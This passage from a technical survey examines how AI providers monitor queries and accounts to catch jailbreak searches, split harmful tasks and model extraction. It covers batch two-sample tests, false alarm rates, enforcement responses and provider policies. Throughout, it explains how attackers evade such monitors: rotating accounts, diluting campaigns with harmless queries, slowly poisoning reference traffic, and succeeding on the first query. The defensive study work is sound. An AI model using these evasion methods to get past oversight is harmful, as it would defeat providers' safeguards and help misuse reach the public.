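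None of the ten stopped the attacks within both limits. The table gives the main results for attackers who made one attempt per part. The last row is a reference case outside the ten, because it uses information no provider could have.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% |
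| Adapted version of TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Language model reading a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact list of parts, all accounts together | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact list of parts, each account separately | 100% | 0% |
| Reference case that knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

Three other monitors let through about 94% of attacks and still slightly exceeded the 1% limit. On task families not used in training or calibration, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. In tests with many harmless requests for the same parts, 100% succeeded within two attempts.

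The rows for the two adapted monitors are weak evidence about the original systems. The adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor used a very small language model as its reviewer and showed it only the first 400 characters of a request. Nearly all the matched harmless requests opened with background text longer than that, so the reviewer never saw the actual question in those requests. The adapted TwinGate read only the first 64 tokens. It recognised the parts better after repairs, but it still had no usable threshold within the limits.

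The results with the exact list are more informative, because a monitor that has it makes no errors in interpreting requests. To stop every attack, this monitor had to refuse more than a fifth of the matched harmless requests. Even without interpretation errors, it stopped no attacks when it kept a separate record for each account, because the attacker used a new account every time.

The harm these refusals would do to a provider depends on how common such requests are. In one simulated stream, they made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so refusing a quarter of them affected about 0.016% of all harmless requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues warn that this small percentage makes the policy look less harmful than it is. The refusals would all fall on people who legitimately need to make such requests, such as security engineers. Nobody has published the share of such requests in a real provider's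 traffic.

#### Why TwinGate's own test looked better

The two results differ mostly because the studies used different kinds of harmless requests. TwinGate's test data contained hundreds of thousands of harmless tasks, but the researchers did not match them part by part to the harmful ones. The encoder could therefore learn which combinations of subjects tend to serve a harmful purpose. In the later study, harmless users asked for exactly the parts that attackers needed, so these combinations no longer distinguished the two groups.

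The same difference probably explains why retries hurt the attacker in one study and helped in the other. Storing a failed attempt makes a monitor stricter towards similar requests. This causes few wrongful refusals if only attackers send such requests, but if harmless users send them too, the monitor soon exceeds its limit on wrongful refusals. Real traffic lies between these conditions, and the share of similar requests that come from harmless users probably varies by subject. Many people need ordinary programming functions, but far fewer have an innocent reason to ask how to carry out a rare laboratory procedure.

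### What carries over to repeated jailbreak attempts

Both the May and August studies mainly concern split tasks, which become harmful only when one person combines the answers, so monitoring has to identify that person. Jailbreak attempts are easier to defend against in this respect, because a successful one produces an answer that is harmful whoever receives it. If fifty similar attempts arrive from fifty accounts, the provider can tighten its checks on all such requests without finding out whether they come from one attacker or from fifty people who copied a prompt from a forum.

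The proof by Sun, Zhao and colleagues doesn't show that monitors must fail against repeated jailbreak attempts, even when the attacker's accounts can't be linked. It requires that each request be acceptable by itself and that harmless users ask for the same things in a way the monitor can't distinguish from the attacker's requests. But few harmless users send dozens of disguised versions of a question that the model has refused.

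A monitor could fail when a well-disguised attempt closely resembles honest questions from pharmacists or novelists, because it must then choose between missing attacks and refusing harmless users. Retries from new accounts make that choice harder. The limit also applies when the provider wants to act against people instead of requests, since closing fifty accounts is justified only if they belong to attackers.

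The red-teaming by Brown and colleagues is more direct evidence, because it included jailbreaks. But it doesn't show that the monitor would catch a short search in time. The fast attacker usually needs only one or two queries. If the moderate attacker's queries are spread over several clusters, a query may succeed before any cluster contains enough evidence.

A monitor that covers all accounts can identify a person's first query as suspicious if someone else has already tried the same jailbreak and triggered a review, because it can group the new query with the earlier ones. A single account's history could not provide that warning. This helps against prompts that circulate publicly, but not against the first person to use a new one.

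### Reliable identity and the price of an account

Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a provider needs information from outside the requests, or some control over what an attacker can do with the answers. To get outside information, they suggest reliable links between accounts, reputation, payment, rate limits, and credentials that confirm a user's standing without revealing their identity. To control how the answers are used, they suggest limiting each user to the permissions a task requires, restricting tools, and running the model's programs in a closed environment, so that the answers are harder to combine elsewhere.

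Links between accounts don't have to be perfect to be useful against jailbreak searches. Suppose that the provider closes each account at its fifth flag, the attacker always opens another, and the provider recognises the new account as the same person's with probability λ, which ends the attack. If s is the chance of success on one account, the overall chance is

s / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − λ)].

For the moderate attacker, s is 38%. If the provider can't link any accounts, λ is 0 and the attacker always succeeds eventually. The chance of success falls to 55% if the provider recognises half of the new accounts, and to 40% if it recognises nine in ten. Even unreliable links therefore remove much of the benefit of having many accounts, but they can't reduce the chance below the 38% that the attacker has on the first account.

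Charging for accounts mainly protects against long searches, such as those for universal jailbreaks, while linking accounts also helps against shorter ones. With the same rule and no links, the moderate attacker uses 2.6 accounts on average before succeeding. At an invented price of $10 per account, that would cost about $26, which would deter hardly anyone. The slow attack would use the 66,000 accounts calculated earlier, which would cost $660,000.

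Both measures burden honest users. Identity checks reduce privacy and exclude people who can't or won't provide documents, and a fee excludes those who can't pay. Attackers may also buy or steal accounts that have already passed the checks. An account also doesn't always correspond to one person. A company that builds a product on a provider's model may send requests from thousands of customers through a single account, and a monitor that combines evidence across those requests could flag unrelated customers as a single attacker.

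## Testing a whole batch of traffic for a shift

A cross-account monitor has to group related requests before it can combine their evidence. A provider can skip that step by comparing all the queries from a period such as a day with ordinary traffic. AISI called for this batch-level monitoring in February 2026.

The usual method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One set is reference traffic the provider believes is free of attacks, and the other is the new batch. Suppose 2% of the reference queries concern locks and alarms, compared with 5% of the new batch. If harmless batches of that size rarely differ so much from the reference traffic, something about the traffic has changed, even if no single query looks suspicious.

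The test produces one number that measures how much the new batch differs from the reference. To learn which values are unusual, the provider runs the same test on many harmless batches. If 12 of 1,000 harmless batches differ from the reference by more than the new batch does, the new batch has a p-value of 0.012. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) calibrates its test this way, without examples of the anomaly. A batch test can therefore detect a new kind of jailbreak if the jailbreak changes the traffic enough.

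### Maximum mean discrepancy

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) used a common two-sample test, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to detect model extraction. In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by training another model on its answers.

A text encoder first turns each query into a position, as in the similarity monitors described earlier. If x₁ to xₘ are the positions of the reference queries and y₁ to yₙ those of the new batch, then

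MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The function k, called a kernel, scores the similarity of two positions, from 1 if they coincide to almost 0 if they are far apart. The first term is the average similarity between two reference queries, and the second is the same average for two queries in the new batch. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference query and a new one. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are nearly equal and the total is close to zero. If they don't, queries tend to resemble their own set more than the other, and the total is positive.

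For example, suppose the average similarity is 0.2 between two ordinary queries, 0.8 between two attack queries, and 0.1 between an ordinary query and an attack query. For a batch of only attack queries, MMD² is 0.2 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8.

Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between harmless batches, so 5% of those comparisons exceeded it. In use, only 0.3% of harmless batches did, probably because the detector compared each new batch with 20 reference batches and averaged the results, which removes much of the random variation.

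### How ordinary traffic dilutes an attack

A real batch would contain mostly harmless queries. To see what this does to the test, it helps to think of MMD as a distance between two averages. The kernel in effect gives every query a position in a larger space, and MMD is the distance between the average position of the reference and that of the batch. Write μ_P for the average position of ordinary queries and μ_A for that of attack queries. If attack queries make up a share e of the batch, the batch's average position is (1 − e)μ_P + eμ_A. Subtracting μ_P leaves e(μ_A − μ_P), so

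MMD² = e² × ‖μ_A − μ_P‖².

In the example, MMD² is 0.8 when every query in the batch is an attack, 0.008 when 10% are, and 0.00008 when 1% are.

A larger batch can compensate for an attack's small share of the traffic, because chance differences between harmless batches shrink as the batches grow. If the reference grows too, the chance variation in MMD² is proportional to 1/n, where n is the batch size. The attack, whose share of the batch is e, stands out only if e² is large compared with 1/n, so the required batch size grows in proportion to 1/e². When the attack's share falls from 10% to 1%, the provider needs a batch about 100 times as large.

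The product n × e² therefore indicates how visible an attack is. The first four rows below give Liu and colleagues' measurements on five pairs of attack and ordinary traffic. The last row is hypothetical and resembles PAIR's twenty queries in a small stream of traffic.

| Batch size (n) | Attack share (e) | Attack queries | n × e² | Attacked batches caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
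| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 4.8% |
| 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 3.75 | 74.4% |
| 1,500 | 10% | 150 | 15 | 93.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 0.04 | Not tested |

With 20 attack queries among 10,000, n × e² is less than a sixth of its value in the first row, where the test caught almost nothing, so the test would probably raise an alarm about as often as it does on a harmless batch. The test caught about three quarters of attacked batches when n × e² was 3.75. To reach that value, the attacker would have to send about 194 of the 10,000 queries. If the attacker's share stayed at 0.2%, the batch would need about 940,000 queries, including nearly 1,900 from the attacker. The provider could also reach 3.75 by testing a batch of about 107 queries that included the same 20, but it would first need a way to select those 107.

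If a provider received ten million queries a day (an invented figure), an attacker would need to send about 6,100 in one day to reach 3.75. PAIR and other attacks that take tens of queries fall far short of that number. A full Best-of-N run of 10,000 variants would exceed it if the attacker sent them all on one day. AISI's search, with 660,000 queries, would exceed it every day even if spread evenly over three months. If 7,000 people copied a jailbreak from a forum and each used it once on the same day, they would also exceed it together, although none of their accounts would have a history of attempts.

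These estimates assume that jailbreak queries differ from ordinary traffic as much as the extraction queries did. If the average positions of jailbreak queries and ordinary traffic were twice as far apart, a batch a quarter of the size would be enough.

### Searching for the part that changed

MMD with a fixed kernel compares the traffic as a whole, while an adaptive test looks for the particular kinds of query that have become more common. Grosso and colleagues' version uses a small number of kernels that move during training. The kernels start broad to cover a wide area, then narrow as they move toward regions where the batch contains more or less data than expected from the reference.

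Searching for the right region can make a small attack much easier to find. Suppose all 20 attack queries fall in a region that normally holds 0.1% of traffic, or 10 queries in a batch of 10,000. The count rises to 30. If harmless queries are independent, a given region of that size would reach 30 by chance in about one batch in four million, so a test that checked 1,000 such regions would give a false alarm in only about one batch in 4,000. But if the attack falls in a region that normally holds 1% of traffic, the count rises from 100 to 120. A test that checked 100 regions of that size would find at least one with at least 120 queries in more than 90% of harmless batches.

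The more places a test searches, the more chance clusters it finds in harmless batches, so Grosso and colleagues limit the number of kernels. Calibration controls the false positive rate by raising the threshold, which makes weak attacks harder to detect. The researchers designed their test for rare anomalies, but in their text experiment, lines written by a language model made up 2% to 20% of batches of 1,000, which is 10 to 100 times the 0.2% in the example.

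*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies an adaptive test directly to jailbreaks. The test compares hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt. A provider already computes these for every query, so the test would not need a separate encoder. It needs only an attack-free reference. It returns a score for the batch and the hidden-state features that account for the difference.

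On the llama3-jailbreaks data set, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also revealed two groups of jailbreaks, those that put additional scaffolding around the request and those that made it directly. The two groups differed from ordinary prompts in nearly unrelated directions, so a monitor that measured only one of these directions could miss the other group. Harmless prompts showed the same division, though, so neither direction is by itself a sign of an attack.

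The paper's abstract doesn't give dilution levels, detection rates or false positive rates. "Significantly better" could mean that the test catches attacks when they make up 1% of traffic or only when they make up 20%, and a provider would need to know which before relying on the test.

### From test data to real traffic

The best measured evidence is about model extraction and applies to jailbreaks only by analogy. In their main tests, Liu and colleagues used 14 pairs of attack and ordinary traffic, in batches of 1,500 queries. Their detector caught 59.0% of batches in which attack queries made up 5% of the traffic, 93.7% at 10%, and 100% at 25% or more. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless batches. A rival method caught 70.5% at the 5% level but wrongly flagged 14.2% of harmless batches.

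The detector would probably perform worse on real traffic than it did in these tests. For each pair, the harmless batches and the reference came from the same pool of queries, such as film reviews or news texts. Real traffic covers many more subjects, and the mix changes over time.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) ran the same MMD test on WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations. Khilar treated each internet address as an account and compared each week's traffic with that of earlier weeks. To simulate an attack, Khilar replaced ordinary accounts with 50 cooperating ones, each only as active as a typical user, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. The threshold was meant to raise false alarms in 1% of weeks without an attack, but it raised them in 11.6%. The test caught 60% of campaigns that collected answers to maths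 problems, 32% of those that collected computer code and 1% of those that covered a broad range of subjects. The cooperating accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in these tests, so ordinary traffic diluted the attack far less than it would at a large provider.

The false alarms come from ordinary changes in traffic. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may send templated requests from several accounts. Such changes also limit how much a larger batch helps, because chance variation shrinks as the batch grows but real differences between harmless weeks don't. If those differences are typically as large as the shift caused by an attack making up 2% of traffic, an attack making up 0.2% will stay hidden however many queries the provider collects.

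#### Campaigns padded with harmless queries

Attackers can also dilute their own traffic with ordinary prompts. When Khilar made ordinary prompts half of each cooperating account's queries, the best of the first set of detectors caught less than a quarter of the campaigns. Khilar then tried detectors that pooled all accounts' queries by topic and looked for unusual concentrations within each topic. Four versions, each correcting differently for changes in topic popularity, raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of weeks without attacks. A threshold based on the full history reduced false alarms to the intended rate, but the detector then caught only 20% of the diluted campaigns.

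A monitor that kept the accounts separate did better. For each account, it calculates the direction in which the account's queries differ from ordinary traffic and ignores the size of the difference. It then looks for a group of accounts that differ in the same direction. Padding makes each account's difference smaller but barely changes its direction. On 17 later weeks that Khilar had not used in its design, the monitor caught 50% to 96% of padded campaigns, with a false positive rate of at most 1.9%. Information about who sent each query is therefore still useful even if no single account looks unusual.

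Scale remains a problem for this monitor. Khilar found no detector that was both accurate and reliably calibrated when cooperating accounts made up 2.5% or less of the total, and fifty accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%.

#### When the reference already contains attacks

A two-sample test also depends on clean reference traffic, which a provider can't be sure it has. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the reference to see what would happen:

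| Attack share of the reference | Harmless batches flagged | Caught at 5% attack share | Caught at 10% attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The test works worst when the batch and the reference contain the same share of attack queries, because the two then don't differ. Harmless batches also start to look abnormal. This is a practical problem for jailbreaks because some users attempt them every day. A batch test would detect a rise above that normal level, but a campaign that grew slowly enough could become part of the reference. In Khilar's tests, a campaign that built up gradually over the calibration weeks reduced the account-based monitor's detection rate from 98% to 32%.

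#### How far the analogy holds

Extraction is in some ways easier to detect than jailbreaking, because the attacker needs thousands of answers and evading detection makes the stolen data less useful. In Khilar's main test, the copied model gained 24% to 48% less from a campaign in which half the prompts were ordinary. In a test by Liu and colleagues, attackers who chose more ordinary-looking queries reduced detection at the 5% level from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but their copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. For a jailbreak attacker, extra harmless queries cost money but don't make the harmful answer any less useful.

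In other ways, jailbreaks may be easier to detect than extraction. A jailbreak search tends to produce refusals and strange variants of a forbidden request, while extraction queries are often ordinary questions. A provider could therefore run a two-sample test on classifier scores or refusal rates instead of on the text. It is unclear how much this would help, because the detectors in the studies described here used the queries or the model's hidden states.

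### What a batch alarm leaves undone

Liu and colleagues' detector gives one result for the whole batch. It doesn't identify the account or query responsible, so the provider can't refuse a request or close an account based on the alarm alone.

The same calculation offers a starting point for finding the queries. For a query at position q, the provider can calculate

w(q) = (1/n) Σⱼ k(q, yⱼ) − (1/m) Σᵢ k(q, xᵢ),

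which is its average similarity to the new batch minus its average similarity to the reference. Queries of a kind that has become more common score high. In the earlier example, with attack queries at 5% of the batch, an attack query would score about 0.035 on average and an ordinary one about −0.005. But queries about a harmless subject that happened to be popular that day would also score high, and someone would have to read them to tell the difference.

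Another approach is to divide the batch by account, topic or hour and test each part. If the attack is concentrated in one part, it makes up a much larger share of that part than of the whole batch. However, running more tests produces more false alarms. With a false positive rate of 0.3% per test and 100 independent parts, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%. Small parts also need their own threshold because they vary more by chance.

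Monitors that keep account information can help investigators identify the accounts in a campaign. When one of Khilar's detectors raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. A separate test started with 30% of the cooperating accounts already known. A search for accounts that differed from ordinary traffic in the same direction as the known ones recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. That test assumed that the provider knew how many accounts to look for.

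A correctly identified group of accounts may still be innocent. When ten accounts sent questions from a standard maths test, as a customer comparing models might, Khilar's account-based monitor, using one of the encoders, raised an alarm in every week tested.

The provider also has to wait for the batch to fill. A provider that receives ten million queries a day collects 1,500 in 13 seconds, but a single account that sends one query a minute takes 25 hours to produce that many. Collecting the 940,000 or so queries needed to detect an attack at 0.2% of traffic would take the same provider more than two hours. By then, the attacker would have sent nearly 1,900 queries, more than most of the attacks described earlier need to succeed.

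## Setting thresholds, responding to alarms and testing the monitor

Even an alarm raised in time is of little use to a provider unless the monitor's alarms are right often enough to justify acting on them. How often they are right depends on the traffic as well as the monitor.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider handles a million conversations, of which 100 are attacks. Its monitor has 65.8% recall and a 1.47% false positive rate, the figures Brown and colleagues measured for their cross-account monitor in the larger of their two traffic mixes. The monitor would catch about 66 attacks and flag about 14,700 harmless conversations, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

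In general, if attacks make up a share π of conversations, r is the recall and w the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)w).

The table applies this formula to the cross-account monitor and to the detector from *JailbreaksOverTime*, which was retrained weekly and caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Attacks per million conversations | Real alarms, cross-account monitor | Real alarms, retrained detector |
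|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 31% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 9% |

The table's results for the two can't be compared directly, because the detector judged single prompts and the monitor had to find attacks spread over many conversations. But when attacks are rare, ten out of eleven alarms are false even for the detector, which is much more accurate.

The estimate of 66 catches is probably too high. Brown and colleagues tested up to 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, whereas the example has 10,000. With that much traffic, more harmless requests would fall into the same clusters as the attack, and some would look suspicious enough to displace the attacker's requests from the evidence the reviewer reads. The provider would then have to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1.47%, and so miss more attacks.

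For half of the alarms to be real at 65.8% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0066%. A second check can provide part of that improvement. If a slower, more careful model clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, 147 false alarms and 59 real ones remain, so 29% of the remaining alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, people would need about 17 hours to review these, compared with about 1,230 hours for the original alarms. The second model would probably clear fewer false alarms than this, because language models often misjudge the same conversations.

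The provider can also apply the monitor only where attacks are more common. Suppose that 1% of conversations come from accounts with earlier flags, and these conversations include half of the attacks. If the monitor checks only those, it catches 33 attacks and raises 146 false alarms, so 18% of its alarms are real. But it misses every attack from an account with no earlier flags.

### Choosing a response

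A response is worthwhile if the harm it prevents when the alarm is real outweighs the harm it does when the alarm is false. If q is the chance that an alarm is real, B the benefit of stopping an attack and C the cost of acting against a harmless user, the provider should act when

B/C > (1 − q)/q.

With q at 0.45%, the right-hand side is about 220. A ten-second delay easily meets this condition for a dangerous attack, since delaying all 14,700 harmless conversations makes their users wait about 41 hours in total. Suspension is much harder to justify, because it could cut off up to 14,700 harmless users to stop 66 attackers. One monitor can therefore have several thresholds, with a low one for delays and a much higher one for suspensions.

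| Response | Speed | Harm to a harmless user | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | Immediate | One lost answer, or an interrupted task | That this version failed |
| Slow the account down | Immediate | Waiting | Little, if the delay resembles ordinary congestion |
| Require proof of identity | Minutes to days | Loss of privacy, or of access for people without documents | That the account is under suspicion |
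| Send to human review | Hours to days | A stranger reads private text | Nothing until the reviewer acts |
| Suspend the account | Immediate once decided | Loss of access, sometimes for a whole company | That the provider has detected the account, and roughly how long it took |

Refusing each suspicious request is fast and does limited harm, but it also gives feedback to a program searching for a jailbreak. The only feedback AISI's automated attack needed was whether the classifier had blocked each query. Suspending an account gives feedback only once, so the attacker loses an account for each piece of information.

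Slowing an account down works best when combined with review. In the earlier model, the moderate attacker succeeds 63% of the time if the provider waits for five flags and the attacker can send ten more queries during the review. If the provider slows the account so that the attacker can send only one more query in that period, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time. Most of those successes come before the fifth flag, so the delay can't prevent them.

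A provider can also require proof of identity before any alarm. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers need separate approval for its specialist cyber models, and the approval covers only a particular person or service, project and product. This spares ordinary users an identity check and makes replacement accounts harder to get for the models whose misuse would do most damage. The approval requirement doesn't help if an attacker steals an approved customer's login.

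### Stated policies and published counts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they act against accounts as well as individual requests. OpenAI's rules depend on the type of misuse. For cybersecurity, customers who lose access can ask OpenAI to restore it before a seven-day period ends. The company says it is still calibrating these checks.

For GPT-5 and later models, OpenAI says it returns an error and sends a warning email if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access. The warning period gives customers time to find a misbehaving user. However, a program that sends one query a minute makes about 10,000 queries in seven days, as many as a full Best-of-N run, so the provider needs faster measures to stop a search for a jailbreak.

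Many of these customers are companies whose own users reach the model through an app. They can attach a stable code, called a safety identifier, to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole company. OpenAI recommends these codes but doesn't require them, and it warns that blocking a user achieves little if the person can open a new account with the app. How well the monitor can track one person therefore depends partly on how well the customer manages its accounts. OpenAI may also act on several accounts together. *Our commitment to community safety*, The AI Brief's summary of an OpenAI post, lists disabling an account, banning the same user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones.

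Anthropic's listed reasons for banning an account include repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms and sign-ups from unsupported countries. Users can appeal a ban.

Google says its staff may manually review a Gemini API project that consistently shows suspicious activity. It may respond with an email, temporary usage limits, suspension or, as a last resort, permanent closure. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* counts attempts to get round safety protections as violations, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the user's entire Google account. A false alarm could therefore affect a user's access to other Google services.

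The companies publish much less about how well these policies work. Anthropic (2025) reported in its Transparency Hub that it had banned 690,000 accounts from January to June 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. For the second half of the year, Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts. That total can include breaches of its terms and regional restrictions, so it doesn't measure how many jailbreakers Anthropic caught.

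The appeals don't give a false positive rate either. In the first half of 2025, the number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 3% of the number of appeals it received and 0.14% of the number of bans it issued. But some harmless users never appeal, and someone who opened hundreds of accounts to abuse them has little reason to. Calculating a false positive rate would also require the number of harmless accounts Anthropic monitored, and calculating recall would require the number of attackers it missed.

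Case reports have the same limitation. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises OpenAI's description of several operations. In one, the company banned a ChatGPT account after linking it to a covert influence campaign against Japan's prime minister. Such cases are evidence that OpenAI sometimes detects serious misuse and acts on it, but they don't show how often it does so or after how many queries.

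### The cost of keeping histories

Storing the conversation history is seldom the main obstacle, and searching and protecting it costs more. If a million conversations a day average 10,000 characters each, 30 days of history takes up about 300 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

Wang and colleagues measure a safeguard's delay as the average response time with it minus the average without it. If a monitor calls a slow reviewer only occasionally, this difference can be small even when some users wait much longer. For example, if 1% of users wait an extra five seconds and the rest have no extra delay, the average delay is only 0.05 seconds. A provider should therefore also look at the longest delays, especially if the same users keep experiencing them.

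The privacy risk is harder to measure. Conversations can contain medical details, legal advice or details of unreleased products, and anything a provider stores can leak, or a court may order the provider to hand it over. Anthropic says it limits this risk for its most capable models by preventing employees from reading retained conversations by default, allowing only a small group of approved reviewers to open flagged ones, and recording each access in a tamper-proof log.

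Google keeps Gemini API prompts and replies for 55 days. On its cloud service, retention depends on the model and the contract, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. For ordinary Google models, Google may log prompts for up to 90 days if a classifier detects suspicious activity, but by default it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement. It logs all use of the most capable OpenAI and Anthropic models for up to 30 days, unless the model's provider has approved an exemption.

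A shorter history protects privacy but helps patient attackers. Someone who sends one query every three days leaves only about ten queries in a 30-day history, or about 18 in a 55-day one. One compromise is to delete the text and keep a small summary, such as a running score or a fingerprint. Google Cloud may process logs for one of its cyber models into "anonymized shingles". In text matching, shingles are short overlapping runs of words, similar to those that Blacklight turns into fingerprints. They could reveal near-copies without anyone reading the conversation, but not reworded requests.

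#### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

If a monitor exempts trusted customers, an attacker can avoid it by using a trusted customer's account. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that some misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen business credentials, and that Anthropic found these cases difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

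OpenAI partly makes up for the missing history of customers with zero data retention by checking their single requests more strictly. It may block individual cyber requests as well as limit accounts. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across these customers' requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models.

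Anthropic's similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends its alerts to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer has to staff the review queue. The speed of the response will depend on those reviewers, and when attacks are rare, most of the alerts they read will be false. If the customer is the attacker, it has no reason to act on an alert. Storing each customer's history separately probably also makes it harder to connect attempts at different companies, unless the system shares fingerprints or scores between them.

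### Attacks that need only one or two queries

Query history cannot warn the provider of an attack that succeeds on its first query. The provider can instead make that query less likely to succeed, block the answer before it reaches the attacker, or learn from the attack quickly enough to protect against later uses of it.

#### Stronger filters

A stronger filter can also turn a short attack into a longer one, which gives the account monitor more flags to count. The function-calling attack described earlier succeeded on 78.7% of requests with one query. Suppose a filter blocks and flags 90% of those successful answers, and an attacker who fails keeps trying. Each query then has a 7.9% chance of success, and the attack needs about 13 queries on average instead of one or two. An alarm at the fifth flag would come too late 41% of the time, and an alarm at the first flag 10% of the time.

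This calculation assumes that each attempt's chance of passing the filter is independent of the others. If one disguise reliably gets past the filter, an attack that uses it still takes only one query. Providers therefore combine filters that examine different things. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity, which may reveal a harmful purpose that the wording hides. Testers spent more than 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak Constitutional Classifiers, which suggests that a strong filter can make the search for a jailbreak much longer.

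#### Checking the answer before releasing it

A check on the reply has to finish before the attacker reads the harmful part, and the safest method is to hold back the whole reply until the check is done. If a model takes 20 seconds to write a reply, the user waits at least that long for the first word. Checking and releasing the reply one paragraph at a time shortens the wait but may let through an early paragraph whose danger becomes clear only later.

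OpenAI delays replies for users it already suspects, which limits the inconvenience but doesn't help against an attacker on a new account. A provider could cover these attackers by delaying all replies on certain subjects, such as detailed answers about dangerous pathogens, whoever asked. Biologists would wait more often than other users, but they would still get their answers.

#### Learning from the first cases

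A jailbreak that many people share gives the provider repeated chances to recognise it. *JailbreaksOverTime* tested two ways of using these chances, on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreak sequence was simulated. The researchers used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to estimate which prompts people used each day.

The first method retrains a detector every week on labels the detector produced itself, after a person has labelled the first month of data. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, as many as retraining with correct labels did. A detector trained only on the first month caught 95.8% at the same false positive rate. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of each week's new ones.

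A detector that learns from its own labels can also reinforce its mistakes. When people labelled only the first week of data and the detector was retrained weekly on its own labels, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without retraining. The detector also caught only 10% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 14% of successful GCG prompts, two types of attack that were not in its training data.

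The second method, active monitoring, is meant for such cases. It tests whether the wording around a harmful request also works with other requests:

1. A moderation classifier checks whether the model's reply was harmful. If not, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the wording around it.
3. The system combines that wording with ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small model.
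4. If the replies cover at least five different types of harm, the system classifies the wording as a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. The second figure is lower because the monitor's first step discards failed attempts. A provider that wants to find working jailbreaks can accept missing these, but one that counts attempts against an account needs another source of evidence for the failed ones.

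Active monitoring caught 51% of successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of successful GCG prompts, far more than the retrained detector did. If it misses a jailbreak the first time, it may still detect it when someone reuses it. With an independent 51% chance of detecting each successful use, it would miss all of the first five only 3% of the time. But its misses are probably not independent, because many came from failing to separate the jailbreak's wording from the request, and that failure would probably recur whenever someone reused the wording.

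The method starts from a finished reply, so it may come too late for the first user. If the moderation classifier has already recognised that reply as harmful, the provider can withhold it and use the remaining steps to recognise later uses of the jailbreak. If 1,000 people a day use a new jailbreak, weekly retraining could allow 7,000 uses before the detector improves, but adding the wording to a list of fingerprints would catch unchanged copies within minutes.

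Combining the two methods raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. In the example of a million conversations, the combination would produce about 1,000 more false alarms and catch an average of 0.1 more attacks. Active monitoring is therefore better suited to showing analysts possible new jailbreaks, as the paper recommends, than to blocking users automatically. The results may not apply to current attackers, because the tests covered single-query, reusable jailbreaks from 2023 and assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

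### Testing with enforcement switched on

A test has to include the provider's response, because an attack that would need 660,000 queries on an exempt account may not get that far on an ordinary one. A useful test could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the thresholds on one period's traffic and test them on a later period's, so that the monitor can't benefit from having seen the attacks.
2. Run attacks of several lengths, including one-query attacks, with refusals, delays and suspensions switched on. If a tester loses an account, add the time and money needed to replace it.
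3. Mix the attacks into harmless traffic at several levels of dilution, as close as possible to the real one. Repeat the test with new samples of harmless traffic, as Brown and colleagues did five times.
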